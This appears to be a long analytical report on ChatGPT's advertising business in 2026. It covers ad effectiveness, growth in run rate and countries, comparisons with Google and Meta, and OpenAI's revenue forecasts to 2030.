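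Even so, I put more weight on this dataset than on all of OpenAI's examples combined, because nobody selected the shops for their success with ChatGPT ads. Sales of 52 cents per dollar spent on ads are poor for a shop unless its new customers come back repeatedly. Schulze also noted that ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations perform much better than its ads, which suggests that ChatGPT users are willing to buy and that the problem is the ads or how OpenAI matches them to users. OpenAI could fix that, and the study can't show whether results have improved since August. Shops are also only part of the market, and a bank or insurer can accept a low conversion rate if each new customer is worth enough.

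### Does fast growth prove that the ads work?

The argument from growth is that the ads must be working for someone, because companies don't keep paying for advertising that fails and annualized revenue rose thirtyfold between March and early December.

In March the argument was very weak, because nearly all the spending was first-time spending and brands fund trials of any new channel. Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, told AdNews that "the upside is in being first, not being efficient." In May Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* still called ChatGPT a test-and-learn exercise, with advertisers unsure which budget to draw on. The president of the agency Go Fish Digital said in Digiday's *'Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place'* that its clients planned to take the money from display advertising and leave their search budgets alone. If they had believed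 ChatGPT could replace Google ads, they would presumably have moved some of their Google money.

By late August, trials are a less plausible explanation for the revenue. A pace of $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month. To reach that with one-month trials of $2,000, OpenAI would need almost 42,000 new advertisers every month, which is hard to reconcile with a total in the tens of thousands. But about 420 new trials of $200,000 each month would bring in the same amount, and there are enough large brands to sustain that for a while. The number of advertisers is therefore little evidence of whether trials explain the revenue, unless OpenAI also publishes how spending is distributed among them.

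OpenAI said that many of its largest clients now advertise in several countries. This repeat spending counts in the ads' favor, since a brand disappointed in the United States would be unlikely to try again in Japan. The growth since August probably means that a good number of advertisers like the results they see. But those are mostly attributed results, so the growth is much weaker evidence that the ads cause sales.

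Data on renewals would go a long way toward settling the question of satisfaction. Here are two imaginary ad businesses with identical revenue:

| Month | Revenue of each business | From new advertisers, business A | From new advertisers, business B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |

Businesses A and B both have an annualized pace of $4.8 million in the third month, but A's advertisers all leave after one try, so its revenue will collapse when it runs out of new ones, while B's stay and spend more. OpenAI could show which business it resembles by grouping advertisers by the month they started and publishing the share of each group still buying after three and six months, along with the group's spending compared with its first month. If the 600 advertisers from March were together spending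 more in September than in March, without discounts or free credits, the objection about trials would no longer hold.

The only outside evidence is old and weak. By Sensor Tower's counts, perhaps half of the brands that had tried advertising on ChatGPT by early April were still buying a noticeable number of ads that month. So many brands dropping out or cutting back within weeks would be a bad sign in an established business, but it might mean little in a test this small, with ads this scarce.

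High renewal rates would not show that the ads produced additional sales, because advertisers can renew for years based on sales credited to the ads, even if those sales would have happened without them. eBay used to buy search ads on its own name. When its economists turned some of them off as an experiment, almost all of the visitors came through the free results instead.

OpenAI is better placed than any advertiser to run that kind of test because it decides who sees each ad. It could withhold a sample of campaigns from a random 5% of users for a month and compare what the two groups bought. To do this, it would have to match buyers to ChatGPT accounts, including people who never clicked an ad, and some users would object. But the result would cover thousands of advertisers, including the florists and language schools that could never afford their own experiment.

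## The size of ChatGPT's ad business beside Google and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $294.7 billion in advertising revenue for 2025. Meta (2026) reported $196.2 billion. The table compares two of OpenAI's annualized figures with those totals.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue in 2025 | $294.7 billion | $196.2 billion |
| $100 million (March) as a share | 0.03% | 0.05% |
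| Time needed to sell $100 million of ads | 3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| $3 billion (December) as a share | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Time needed to sell $3 billion of ads | 3.7 days | 5.6 days |

At its March pace, OpenAI would have needed a year to sell as much advertising as Google sold between breakfast and lunch.

### A pace against a full year

The table makes OpenAI's ad business look larger relative to Google's and Meta's than it is, because it compares OpenAI's recent annualized rate with the other companies' sales over twelve months. Those totals include the slow weeks of January, while the $3 billion rate may be based on a few days around Cyber Monday.

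OpenAI's actual ad revenue for 2026 would be a fairer comparison. OpenAI hasn't published it, but the rates it announced between March and December suggest a total of $700 million to $950 million, depending on how sales rose between announcements and how well they hold up in December. That is about 0.3% of Google's 2025 ad revenue, rather than 1%.

The $100 million figure from March is an annualized rate. If OpenAI's ad sales rose steadily from zero to that rate, they totaled a little under $6 million in the first six weeks. That would be less than 0.02% of the roughly $34 billion of ads Google sold in an average six weeks of 2025.

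OpenAI's annualized $3 billion is 0.9% of Google's ad revenue and 1.2% of Meta's when their third-quarter 2026 figures are also scaled up to a year. Google's ad revenue that quarter was $82.0 billion, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which comes to $325 billion a year. Meta's was $63.1 billion, or $250 billion a year, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

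That still favors OpenAI a little, because Google and Meta also sell more ads over the holidays. Google's ad revenue was $82.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*, a stockbroker's copy of the company's release. That was 11% more than in the previous quarter, and Meta's ad revenue rose 16% over the same period. Google doesn't publish its Cyber Monday sales, which would be the best match for Friar's figure.

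The comparison also makes OpenAI look smaller than it should because the March test covered only the United States, while Google and Meta sell ads nearly everywhere. If half of Google's ad sales were American, OpenAI's $100 million in annualized revenue would equal 0.07% of them.

Google's total also includes money it pays to websites that carry its ads and to companies such as Apple that send it searches. Those payments came to $16.4 billion in the third quarter, a fifth of its ad revenue. If OpenAI's figures exclude its partners' cuts, the fair comparison is with the $65.6 billion that Google kept, which makes $3 billion 1.2% of Google's annual pace instead of 0.9%.

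ChatGPT's ads are closer to Google's search ads than to most of what Meta sells. Search and related services brought Google $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reported $11.2 billion in revenue from YouTube ads. At $3 billion a year, ChatGPT's ad business was about 1% the size of Google's search business and a fifteenth the size of YouTube's ad business.

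### Revenue per user

Totals favor companies with more users. Dividing by the number of users removes that advantage, but OpenAI and Meta count users differently.

Meta counts people who use at least one of its apps on a given day, so someone who checks both Instagram and WhatsApp counts once. OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT in a given week, including subscribers whose plans have no ads and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell ads. At the end of August, OpenAI put that number at more than 1 billion.

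| Business | Annualized ad revenue | Users | Revenue per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | $250 billion | 3.64 billion a day | $69 |
| ChatGPT in the US, March 2026 | $100 million | About 80 million eligible for ads | $1.25 |
| ChatGPT worldwide, August 2026 | $1 billion | More than 1 billion a week | Under $1 |
| ChatGPT worldwide, December 2026 | $3 billion | More than 1 billion a week (August count) | Under $3 |

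The 80 million is probably a little high, so the true March figure may be somewhat above $1.25.

ChatGPT's revenue per user looks lower in this table because it is based on weekly users, who always outnumber daily users. OpenAI would need to publish a daily count to correct this. If half of its weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day, the December figure would be about $6 per daily user, still less than a tenth of Meta's.

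Much of the remaining gap comes from how people use the products. Instagram shows people an ad every few posts, so they can see dozens in a sitting. A person who asks ChatGPT how to remove a wine stain often leaves with the answer before seeing any ads.

OpenAI's investors presumably see the low revenue per user as room for growth. OpenAI's forecast for 2030 implies revenue of about $36 per weekly user. Meta already earns nearly twice that per daily user, so the amount isn't absurd for an advertising company. But Meta earns that money from a product that people scroll through for entertainment, and OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent.

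Google's revenue per person is harder to estimate because Alphabet doesn't publish how many people see its ads. If the number were 4 billion, which is a guess, Google would have earned about $74 per person in 2025. If it were 5 billion, the figure would be about $59. Both estimates are in Meta's range and far above ChatGPT's figure.

### Google and Facebook at the same age

OpenAI's ad business compares much better with those of Google and Facebook when they were new to advertising. Two days after OpenAI announced its $1 billion pace, Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, estimated that the company would collect about $500 million in its first full year of ads. He compared this with Google's $169 million in the first year after it launched AdWords, its system for buying search ads, and Facebook's $80 million after it launched news feed ads,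 both in today's money.

Battelle's Google figure is fairly accurate. AdWords opened in October 2000, and Google's 2004 prospectus gives total revenue of $86.4 million for 2001, or close to $169 million after inflation. But about $19 million of the $86.4 million came from licensing search technology to other websites and similar business. Advertising alone was $67 million, or about $131 million in Battelle's adjusted dollars.

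His Facebook figure is less reliable. It appears to match Facebook's revenue for 2006, usually put at about $48 million. Facebook introduced its news feed in September of that year, so it earned most of that money before it had a feed to advertise in. It didn't open a full self-serve ad system until November 2007. Its 2012 prospectus lists revenue of $153 million for 2007 and $272 million for 2008, and either year would be a better choice for its first year of advertising.

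Battelle's estimate for OpenAI now looks too low. Based on the rates OpenAI has announced since, its ad revenue had probably passed $500 million by the end of November, with more than two months left in the ad business's first year.

| Business | Year chosen as the first | Revenue in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Google, advertising only | 2001 | $131 million |
| Facebook, Battelle's figure | Apparently 2006 | $80 million |
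| Facebook, after the news feed opened | 2007 | About $250 million |
| Facebook, after self-serve ads opened | 2008 | More than $400 million |
| OpenAI, Battelle's estimate | February 2026 to February 2027 | $500 million |
| OpenAI, from the later run rates | February 2026 to February 2027 | About $1 billion |

OpenAI is ahead in every version of the comparison, but its figure could be anywhere from about two to twelve times Facebook's. Battelle's "more than six times" depends heavily on the choice of year.

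OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of users before it sold an ad. Facebook had about 12 million users at the end of 2006, so even Battelle's $80 million comes to nearly $7 per user. For OpenAI, a first year of $1 billion comes to about $1 per weekly user. By that measure, the young Facebook earned several times as much per user as OpenAI does now.

Battelle writes that companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital advertising in 2001 and about 6% in 2006. The share is now above 70%. He sees this as a handicap for OpenAI, because Google and Facebook grew while advertisers were moving money out of newspapers and television, whereas OpenAI has to take its share from companies that will fight to keep it. By his account, Google and Meta together hold more than half of digital ad spending, and with Amazon and Apple the figure is 63%.

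A mature market helps in the first year, though he is right about the long run. In 2001 Google had to persuade businesses that a line of text beside search results was worth paying for. By 2026 large companies had agencies, online ad budgets and staff whose job was to test new places to advertise. OpenAI could also copy what others had worked out slowly. Google sold AdWords by the impression for about sixteen months before it introduced an auction for clicks in February 2002, while OpenAI switched to clicks in under three months.

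Battelle also projected OpenAI's ad revenue five years ahead by assuming it would grow as fast as Google's did in the first five years of AdWords. This gives about $33 billion, or 66 times his first-year estimate, compared with the $100 billion that OpenAI has forecast. The projection depends heavily on the first-year figure, and starting from $1 billion would give $66 billion. Neither projection is very reliable, because growing 66-fold is far easier in a new market than in one that four companies already dominate.

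### Trivial, or a rival for shoppers?

ChatGPT's $100 million a year is negligible beside the ad revenue of Google or Meta. Meta's ad revenue grew by $35.5 billion in 2025, which is 355 times ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue in March. Meta showed 12% more ads that year and charged 9% more per ad. OpenAI has also shown many more ads, but its prices fell as it did so.

Google's search revenue grew about 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which added roughly $6.8 billion to that quarter. OpenAI's ad business reached an annual pace of $1 billion partway through the same quarter, equal to about $250 million in three months. Google's increase was 27 times as large. Google's totals showed no sign that it was losing customers to ChatGPT. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

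Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) argued that chatbot ads could be unusually lucrative because people tell chatbots their goals directly, whereas Google and Meta have built their businesses partly on inferring them. OpenAI makes the same argument to advertisers, using examples such as choosing business software or planning a renovation.

This argument works better against Meta than against Google. Meta has to guess what people need because they rarely say so on Instagram. People already tell Google when they need a plumber, and advertisers pay well to reach them. ChatGPT users add details, such as the age of the pipes and their budget. That should help OpenAI choose better ads, but in the data that Kaiser and Schulze collected up to August, visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase less than a third as often as visits from Google's search ads.

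ChatGPT's ad revenue is a poor measure of the threat to Google, though, because Google can lose money that OpenAI never collects. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT to find them a hotel instead of searching on Google, and 50 of them (an invented figure) would have clicked a Google ad. At the 72 cents a click implied by Kaiser and Schulze's data, Google loses $36. If ChatGPT shows ads to a quarter of the 1,000, at $25 per thousand impressions, OpenAI earns $6.25. Google's loss is nearly six times OpenAI's gain, and it would be the same if ChatGPT had no ads.

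ChatGPT had been answering such questions for years before February 2026. Ads give OpenAI a direct reason to attract more of them, by building shopping features and improving the answers people want before they buy. Ads also give advertisers somewhere to move their search budgets.

Alphabet's quarterly filing shows a slight sign of pressure. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on ads in Google's search and other services rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, so growth in the first half must have been around 12% or 13%. Growth in ad clicks was slowing while growth in searches was speeding up, so a larger share of searches was probably ending without an ad click.

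One possible reason is that people with something to buy were asking ChatGPT instead. Another is that Google's own AI answers gave people less reason to click, or that the extra searches were about homework and football scores. The filing doesn't show which of these happened. But the average price of a click rose 4%, and weaker bidding would normally have lowered it if advertisers had been leaving Google in large numbers. The agency clients' plans to pay for ChatGPT ads out of their display budgets are also consistent with advertisers staying with Google.

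There is little evidence so far that ChatGPT is taking shoppers from Google, but Google had good reason to watch a chatbot that large brands would pay to advertise in.

### AI search's share of search advertising

eMarketer, a research firm that forecasts ad spending, expects AI search to grow from 0.7% of US search ad revenue to 13.6% in 2029, according to Axios. It would be a mistake to read the 13.6% as money lost by Google. Axios reported that much of the growth should come from OpenAI, but also from Google and Microsoft, which are building AI into their own search engines. A dollar that moves from an ordinary Google result to one of Google's AI answers raises the share without costing Google anything.

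Revenue from ordinary search ads could also keep growing while their share of the market falls from 99.3% to 86.4%, as forecast. That revenue would shrink only if the whole market grew by less than 15% over the forecast period. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the latest year alone.

### How Google and Meta use AI chats to sell ads

Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of its search results, and in AI Mode, which answers searches in the style of a chatbot. It draws these ads from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, while OpenAI had to recruit its advertisers from scratch. A shoe shop that already buys Google ads, for example, can appear beside an AI answer without deciding to try anything new.

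Despite this advantage, Google shows ads on only some of its AI answers. In the tests Kitson described, AI Mode showed ads on about the same share of commercial queries as ChatGPT did. Google may be limiting them because ads beside an AI answer compete with it for attention, or because Google earns more when people go on to the ordinary results.

Google's closest equivalent to ChatGPT is the Gemini app, which Pichai said had reached 1 billion users. In January 2026, days after OpenAI announced its test, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google had no plans for ads in the app. Google's search revenue meant it could easily afford to wait. Because users can switch to a chatbot of similar size without ads, OpenAI can also show fewer ads before they start to leave.

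Meta makes money from AI chats less visibly. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails may later see an ad for boots on Instagram. The European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea were exempt at first, and Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to target ads.

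OpenAI has no feed to put ads in, so it has to sell them in the conversation itself. Meta can leave its chat free of ads and still profit from what people write there by using it to choose the ads in their feeds. Someone who asks about trails may later see an ad for boots and never connect the two. Meta AI had more than 1 billion monthly users in late 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*.

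Meta also has a head start in conversations between customers and businesses. According to PPC Land, people have more than 1 billion active threads with business accounts across its messaging apps every day, and Meta offers those businesses an AI that can answer for them. OpenAI is attempting something similar with Sponsored Agents. Meta's newer personal agent, Muse, is much smaller. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October.

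Neither Google nor Meta reports its AI-related ad revenue separately. Google includes AI Mode ads in its search revenue, and an Instagram sale that results from a chat with Meta AI looks like any other Instagram sale. Google may well earn more from ads beside its AI answers than OpenAI earns from ads in ChatGPT, since it has far more advertisers, but its published accounts don't show whether it does.

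## Growth after March and the forecasts

OpenAI's annualized ad revenue rose from $100 million in March 2026 to about $2 billion in November. In April the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. It will almost certainly miss the 2026 forecast by a wide margin.

| Date | Annualized ad revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | $100 million | A spokesperson, to Reuters |
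| 31 August | $1 billion | OpenAI, in a post |
| Before the holidays | About $2 billion | Sarah Friar, in early December |
| 30 November (Cyber Monday) | $3 billion | Sarah Friar, in early December |

### How fast the business grew

Annualized revenue rose tenfold in the 158 days from 26 March to 31 August. A tenfold rise is about 3.32 doublings, so:

doubling time = 158 days ÷ 3.32 = 48 days

OpenAI passed both milestones shortly before announcing them. It reached the first "within six weeks" of launch and the second in "less than 200 days". The latest dates those phrases allow, 23 March and 28 August, are also 158 days apart.

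The doubling from $1 billion to $2 billion is harder to date, because "before the holidays" could mean most of the autumn. iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Friar said the pace went from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month, which puts the $2 billion in November. The doubling therefore took between 61 days, if OpenAI reached $2 billion at the very end of October, and 87 days, if it did so on Thanksgiving.

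Percentage growth slowed. If annualized revenue had kept doubling every 48 days, it would have been about $3.5 billion by Thanksgiving. Growth in dollars still sped up. OpenAI added $900 million in annualized revenue in the five months to August, then another $1 billion in less than three months.

The $3 billion figure doesn't belong in this calculation. According to iProUP, Friar said the figure was based on a single day's sales and that it was too early to know whether business would stay at that level.

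Many advertisers had received free credits from OpenAI, which would inflate revenue if the company counted them, but OpenAI told AdExchanger that the August figure excludes them (*ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*). AdClarity, which estimates how much companies spend on ads, put October spending on ChatGPT ads at $70.7 million, well below the $120 million to $145 million implied by smooth growth between OpenAI's announcements. iProUP cautioned that the estimate doesn't represent OpenAI's global revenue, and a tracker that misses some countries or some kinds of ad could easily capture only half of the spending. Even so, the estimate makes a far smaller business seem unlikely.

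### New countries

| Date in 2026 | Where ads started |
|---|---|
| 9 February | United States |
| 16–17 April | Canada, Australia, New Zealand |
| 6 June | United Kingdom |
| 22 June | Japan, South Korea |
| 17 August | Brazil, Mexico |
| 24 August | 31 European countries |

Sources give two dates for the April launch, probably because of time zones. TechWyse's *ChatGPT Ads Go Live in Canada, Australia, and New Zealand* (2026) gives 16 April, based on OpenAI's release notes. Gray's *ChatGPT ads start in Australia today* (2026) reports a start on Friday 17 April, which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed.

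OpenAI named the next five countries on 7 May. The launches began before August, though a note OpenAI added to its launch post on 11 August lists all five together as launched. The dates in the table come from *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads reaching 9 total* (2026) by PPC Land, which followed each launch as it happened. The article dates the launches in Brazil and Mexico to 17 August, six days after OpenAI's note. Some users there may have seen ads earlier, because OpenAI introduces them gradually in each country, or the company may have updated its page too soon.

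On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. EcomCrew's *ChatGPT Ads Launch in 31 European Markets on August 24* gives the launch date as 24 August.

Those 31 countries brought the total to 40, the number David Dugan, OpenAI's head of ad sales, mentioned on LinkedIn when the business passed $1 billion. By then, ads had been running in Europe for only a week and in Brazil and Mexico for two weeks. Nearly all of the growth up to August must therefore have come from the other seven countries, and probably most of it from the United States, where OpenAI had started earliest and had the most advanced tools.

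New countries may have contributed more to growth in the autumn. OpenAI said in August that advertisers outside the United States accounted for a growing share of revenue, but it did not give a figure. Its list of countries had reached 63 by 24 September.

Sources disagree on how many countries had ChatGPT ads after the October expansion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the new total as 83, up from 63 in September. But 63 plus 26 is 89, the number iProUP gave in December, citing company data. Perhaps six of the 26 were already on the September list in some form. OpenAI keeps a separate list of the countries where businesses can buy ads through its self-serve tool, so a country could be new to one list but already on the other. The higher figure looks like the better count of places with ads, since it matches the sum and is more recent. EconoTimes mistakenly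 gave 89 as the total for August, when OpenAI was claiming only "over 40" on the last day of the month.

### Self-serve buying and the new advertisers

The other big change was that more businesses could buy ads. OpenAI had promised self-serve buying for April. According to PPC Land, it quietly launched a self-serve interface on 10 April, but with a minimum spend of $50,000. On 5 May, OpenAI opened the interface to all American businesses in permitted categories, dropped the minimum and began selling ads by the click.

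British advertisers had to wait 16 days after ads appeared in their country before they could buy them through the self-serve tool. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads go live in Japan and South Korea* (2026) reported that UK access opened on 22 June. By August OpenAI had shortened the wait. Mexican and Brazilian businesses could use the tool from the first day, and European ones after a week.

OpenAI also expanded advertising in countries where it already showed ads. By early May, advertisers in the United States could reach people who used ChatGPT without logging in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’: OpenAI offers ChatGPT ads to new markets*. That month, OpenAI also introduced a limited form of custom audiences, which let advertisers aim ads at a list of customers. The list must match at least 25,000 ChatGPT users. In June, retailers got product feeds, which let them upload a catalog of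 up to a million items instead of writing each ad by hand.

The number of advertisers grew much faster than revenue.

| | Advertisers | Annualized revenue | Average per advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 600 | $100 million | $167,000 |
| Late August | 20,000 | $1 billion | $50,000 |
| Autumn | 100,000 | $2 billion | $20,000 |

The two later advertiser counts are from The Information. The averages are upper limits because OpenAI said "more than" 600 and "more than" 100,000, and the last row pairs an October count with November revenue. An average of $20,000 a year is about $55 a day, which is similar to a local shop's advertising budget.

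If every advertiser from August kept spending at the same rate, and the 80,000 newcomers accounted for all the growth since, they were spending at most $12,500 a year each on average. The real figure is surely lower, because many of the large brands raised their budgets for the holidays. Some of the 100,000 advertisers may also have stopped. The Information describes them as current users of the platform, while iProUP says they have used it, which would include any who have since quit.

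Having many small advertisers is useful to OpenAI even if they bring in little money. With 600 advertisers, it often had no suitable ad to show. Among 100,000, there are probably at least two selling piano lessons in Leeds, who would bid against each other for the same ad space.

### Revenue for 2026

OpenAI's announcements give the pace on a few dates. Revenue for the whole year has to come from filling in the gaps, so what follows is an estimate. If revenue grows by a constant percentage each day, the amount earned between two dates is:

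revenue = (end pace − start pace) ÷ ln(end pace ÷ start pace) × days ÷ 365

ln is the natural logarithm. From March to August, for example, the formula gives ($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ 2.303 × 158 ÷ 365, or $169 million. The formula doesn't work for the first six weeks because sales started from zero, so the table uses a straight line for that period.

| Period | Annualized pace | Days | Estimated revenue |
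|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | $0 to $100 million | 45 | $6 million |
| 26 March to 31 August | $100 million to $1 billion | 158 | $169 million |
| 31 August to 26 November | $1 billion to $2 billion | 87 | $344 million |
| 26 November to 31 December | Steady at $2 billion or $3 billion | 35 | $192 million or $288 million |
| Whole year | | 325 | $711 million or $807 million |

OpenAI will therefore earn roughly $0.7 billion to $0.8 billion from ads in 2026. The total would be higher if growth came early in each period. It would be about $925 million if annualized revenue grew in straight lines instead of curves, reached $2 billion by the end of October, and held at Cyber Monday's pace through December. Even under these generous assumptions, the total is far below $2.5 billion.

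Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) made a similar calculation at the end of August and got $330 million for the first eight months, nearly twice the $175 million in the table. It assumed that the annualized pace climbed steadily from the beginning of January. That would have put the pace at about $350 million in late March, when OpenAI announced $100 million, so the $175 million figure is closer.

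Digiday also calculated that to earn $2.5 billion by 31 December, OpenAI would need to average $541 million a month from September on and reach a pace of about $12 billion a year by the end of December. Friar's pre-holiday figure was a sixth of that pace. By the estimate above, OpenAI had earned about $520 million by Thanksgiving, so to reach $2.5 billion it would have had to sell nearly seven times its Cyber Monday total every day until New Year's Eve.

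In August, eMarketer analyst Nate Elliot called the target "all but impossible". In December, iProUP was still quoting the April targets of $2.5 billion and $100 billion.

### What OpenAI told investors

A source familiar with OpenAI's presentations to investors gave Axios a forecast for every year to 2030. The right-hand column below shows the growth OpenAI would need if it earned $750 million in 2026 and then grew by the same percentage each year.

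| Year | OpenAI's forecast | Multiple of previous year | Constant growth from $0.75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | | $0.75 billion |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 | $2.5 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 | $8.7 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 | $29 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 | $100 billion |

OpenAI forecasts that its ad revenue will grow 40-fold in four years. If it starts from $750 million instead, revenue must grow 133-fold to reach the same target, or 3.4-fold every year. At that rate, OpenAI would earn in 2027 what it had forecast for 2026, leaving three years instead of four for the 40-fold growth.

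The next forecast to meet is $11 billion for 2027. If OpenAI starts that year with annualized ad revenue of $2 billion, it has to double that rate about every 90 days until December, which is close to its growth this autumn. It would end 2027 with annualized revenue of $33 billion, well above the $25 billion forecast for all of 2028, and would easily meet the later targets. Far more likely, growth keeps slowing, as it did between the summer and the autumn, and OpenAI misses the 2027 forecast too.

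None of this rules out $100 billion eventually. The argument for it is roughly that ChatGPT will have far more users, each will see more ads, advertisers will pay well for those ads because people tell ChatGPT what they want, and the money will come out of budgets that now go to Google, Meta and others. Before the holidays, OpenAI was earning about $2 a year from ads for each of its billion weekly users. To meet the forecast, it would need to earn $36 a year from each of 2.75 billion users, which means 2.75 times as many users and 18 times as much revenue per user.

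### Will there be enough users?

OpenAI had just over 1 billion weekly users at the end of August. Reaching the forecast 2.75 billion would require growth of about 29% a year, which is modest for a service that, according to OpenAI, still had "hundreds of millions" in February. The forecast also covers all of OpenAI's products, so a new app or device could supply some of the users.

OpenAI's forecast of 2.75 billion users may be too high, since that is about a third of humanity and the company doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) says the company reportedly wants employees to work on short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base. If so, OpenAI is making its own forecast harder to meet, although a few quarters of focusing on revenue before a stock market listing need not determine how many users it has in 2030.

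An audience of 2.75 billion is possible, since 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day. But most people in rich countries who want a chatbot already have one, so many of the next 1.75 billion users will live in places where advertisers pay much less to reach them. Some users will also subscribe to Plus and see no ads. A 2.75-fold rise in users could well bring in less than twice the ad revenue.

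### More ads per person

How many ads OpenAI has to show depends on the price. To earn $100 billion from 2.75 billion weekly users, it would need:

| Average CPM in 2030 | Ads per weekly user per day |
|---|---|
| $60 (the launch price) | 1.7 |
| $25 (the price some advertisers paid in April) | 4 |
| $5 (about what Facebook charges) | 20 |

The average American visitor in Comscore's January figures used ChatGPT about ten times a month, for 7.9 minutes each time. Four ads a day, which wouldn't be many on Instagram, would mean twelve ads a visit for that person, or one every 40 seconds. Weekly users presumably visit more often than that average, which includes people who came once. If they came every day, they would see an ad every two minutes.

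At a CPM of $25, OpenAI's pre-holiday revenue works out to about one and a half ads per weekly user per week. Four ads a day would be eighteen times as many.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that reaching every eligible user each day would have meant about five times as many ads as in March. People may also spend far more time with ChatGPT in 2030 than they did in January 2026, especially if it does their shopping and books their holidays. A fivefold rise in ads per user seems quite achievable, but an eighteenfold rise would change the product so much that users would be tempted to leave.

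### Prices

If OpenAI reached 2.75 billion users and showed each of them five times as many ads at today's average price, its annualized revenue would rise from $2 billion to $27.5 billion. The rest would have to come from higher prices. Starting from a CPM of $25, OpenAI would need to charge about $91, roughly 50% more than the launch price.

So far prices have fallen instead, from $60 to $25 in ten weeks. PPC Land noted in August that every published benchmark for ChatGPT ads came from the United States, one of the world's most expensive advertising markets. Each new country probably lowers the average price.

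Prices could rise because advertisers are holding back for reasons OpenAI can fix. Most ad buyers AdExchanger asked said better measurement would get them to spend more. Rajeev Nair of the measurement firm Lifesight, which advertises on ChatGPT, said his company needs about six months of data to model how ads in one place affect sales through another. Until then, he expects the money to stay in "test" budgets. Lifesight has found that ChatGPT conversations without ads lead people to visit a brand's website weeks or months later. If ads do the same, reports that count only quick purchases undervalue them, and advertisers who discover this should bid more.

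Better measurement could also lead advertisers to bid less, if it makes them more certain that their returns are poor. The shops in Kaiser and Schulze's data got back about 52 cents for each dollar of ads. Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker told AdExchanger that many clients see value in being early, but Victor Batista of the agency Jellyfish expects advertisers to weigh returns more heavily as the channel matures. OpenAI's best response is probably to get better at choosing which ads to show, because an advertiser can pay twice as much for an ad that produces twice as many sales and still get the same return.

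### Taking the money from someone else

Even if OpenAI has the users and the ad space, advertisers must have $100 billion to spend there. That is about a third of what Google earned from ads in 2025, and Battelle pointed out that Google and Meta will fight to keep their share.

Outside forecasters expect much smaller sums. eMarketer projects that advertisers will spend $5.41 billion on all AI chatbots in the United States in 2030. AdExchanger reported this as a forecast for OpenAI alone, which overstates what eMarketer expects OpenAI to earn. If half of OpenAI's projected $100 billion came from the United States, that half would be more than nine times eMarketer's figure for the whole US market.

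The eMarketer projection looks too low, though. OpenAI's worldwide ad revenue was already running at $2 billion a year before the holidays. If we guess that $1.4 billion of that was American, US spending on ChatGPT grew fourteenfold between March and November, and ChatGPT alone would reach $5.41 billion by growing less than fourfold in four years. Forecasters also have little data, because the market is ten months old.

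WPP Media, part of one of the world's largest advertising groups, is far more optimistic and estimates that marketers will spend $100 billion worldwide on ads in generative AI search by 2030, according to EcomCrew. OpenAI forecasts the same amount for itself. For both to be right, OpenAI would need the entire market, leaving nothing for Google's AI Mode or any chatbot that starts selling ads in the next four years.

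OpenAI could draw on more than search budgets. Its first clients planned to pay for ChatGPT ads out of their display budgets, and companies also have money for television, sales staff and shop promotions. Some of its revenue could also come from growth in ad spending rather than from incumbents' existing sales. Meta alone added $35.5 billion in ad revenue in 2025. But Meta and Google will compete for that growth with AI answers and chatbots of their own. Even if OpenAI won half of the spending on AI search, an extraordinary result against Google, the market would have to be twice the size that WPP Media expects for OpenAI to reach the forecast revenue.

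## Whether ads pay for free access to ChatGPT

OpenAI has told investors that ads could bring in $100 billion a year, but it tells users that the ads are meant to widen access. In January it said it was planning ads so that more people could use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay." Five days later Sarah Friar told a panel in Davos that OpenAI's mission was advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). By August OpenAI was saying that the ad-supported free plan helped keep ChatGPT available to more than 1 billion weekly users.

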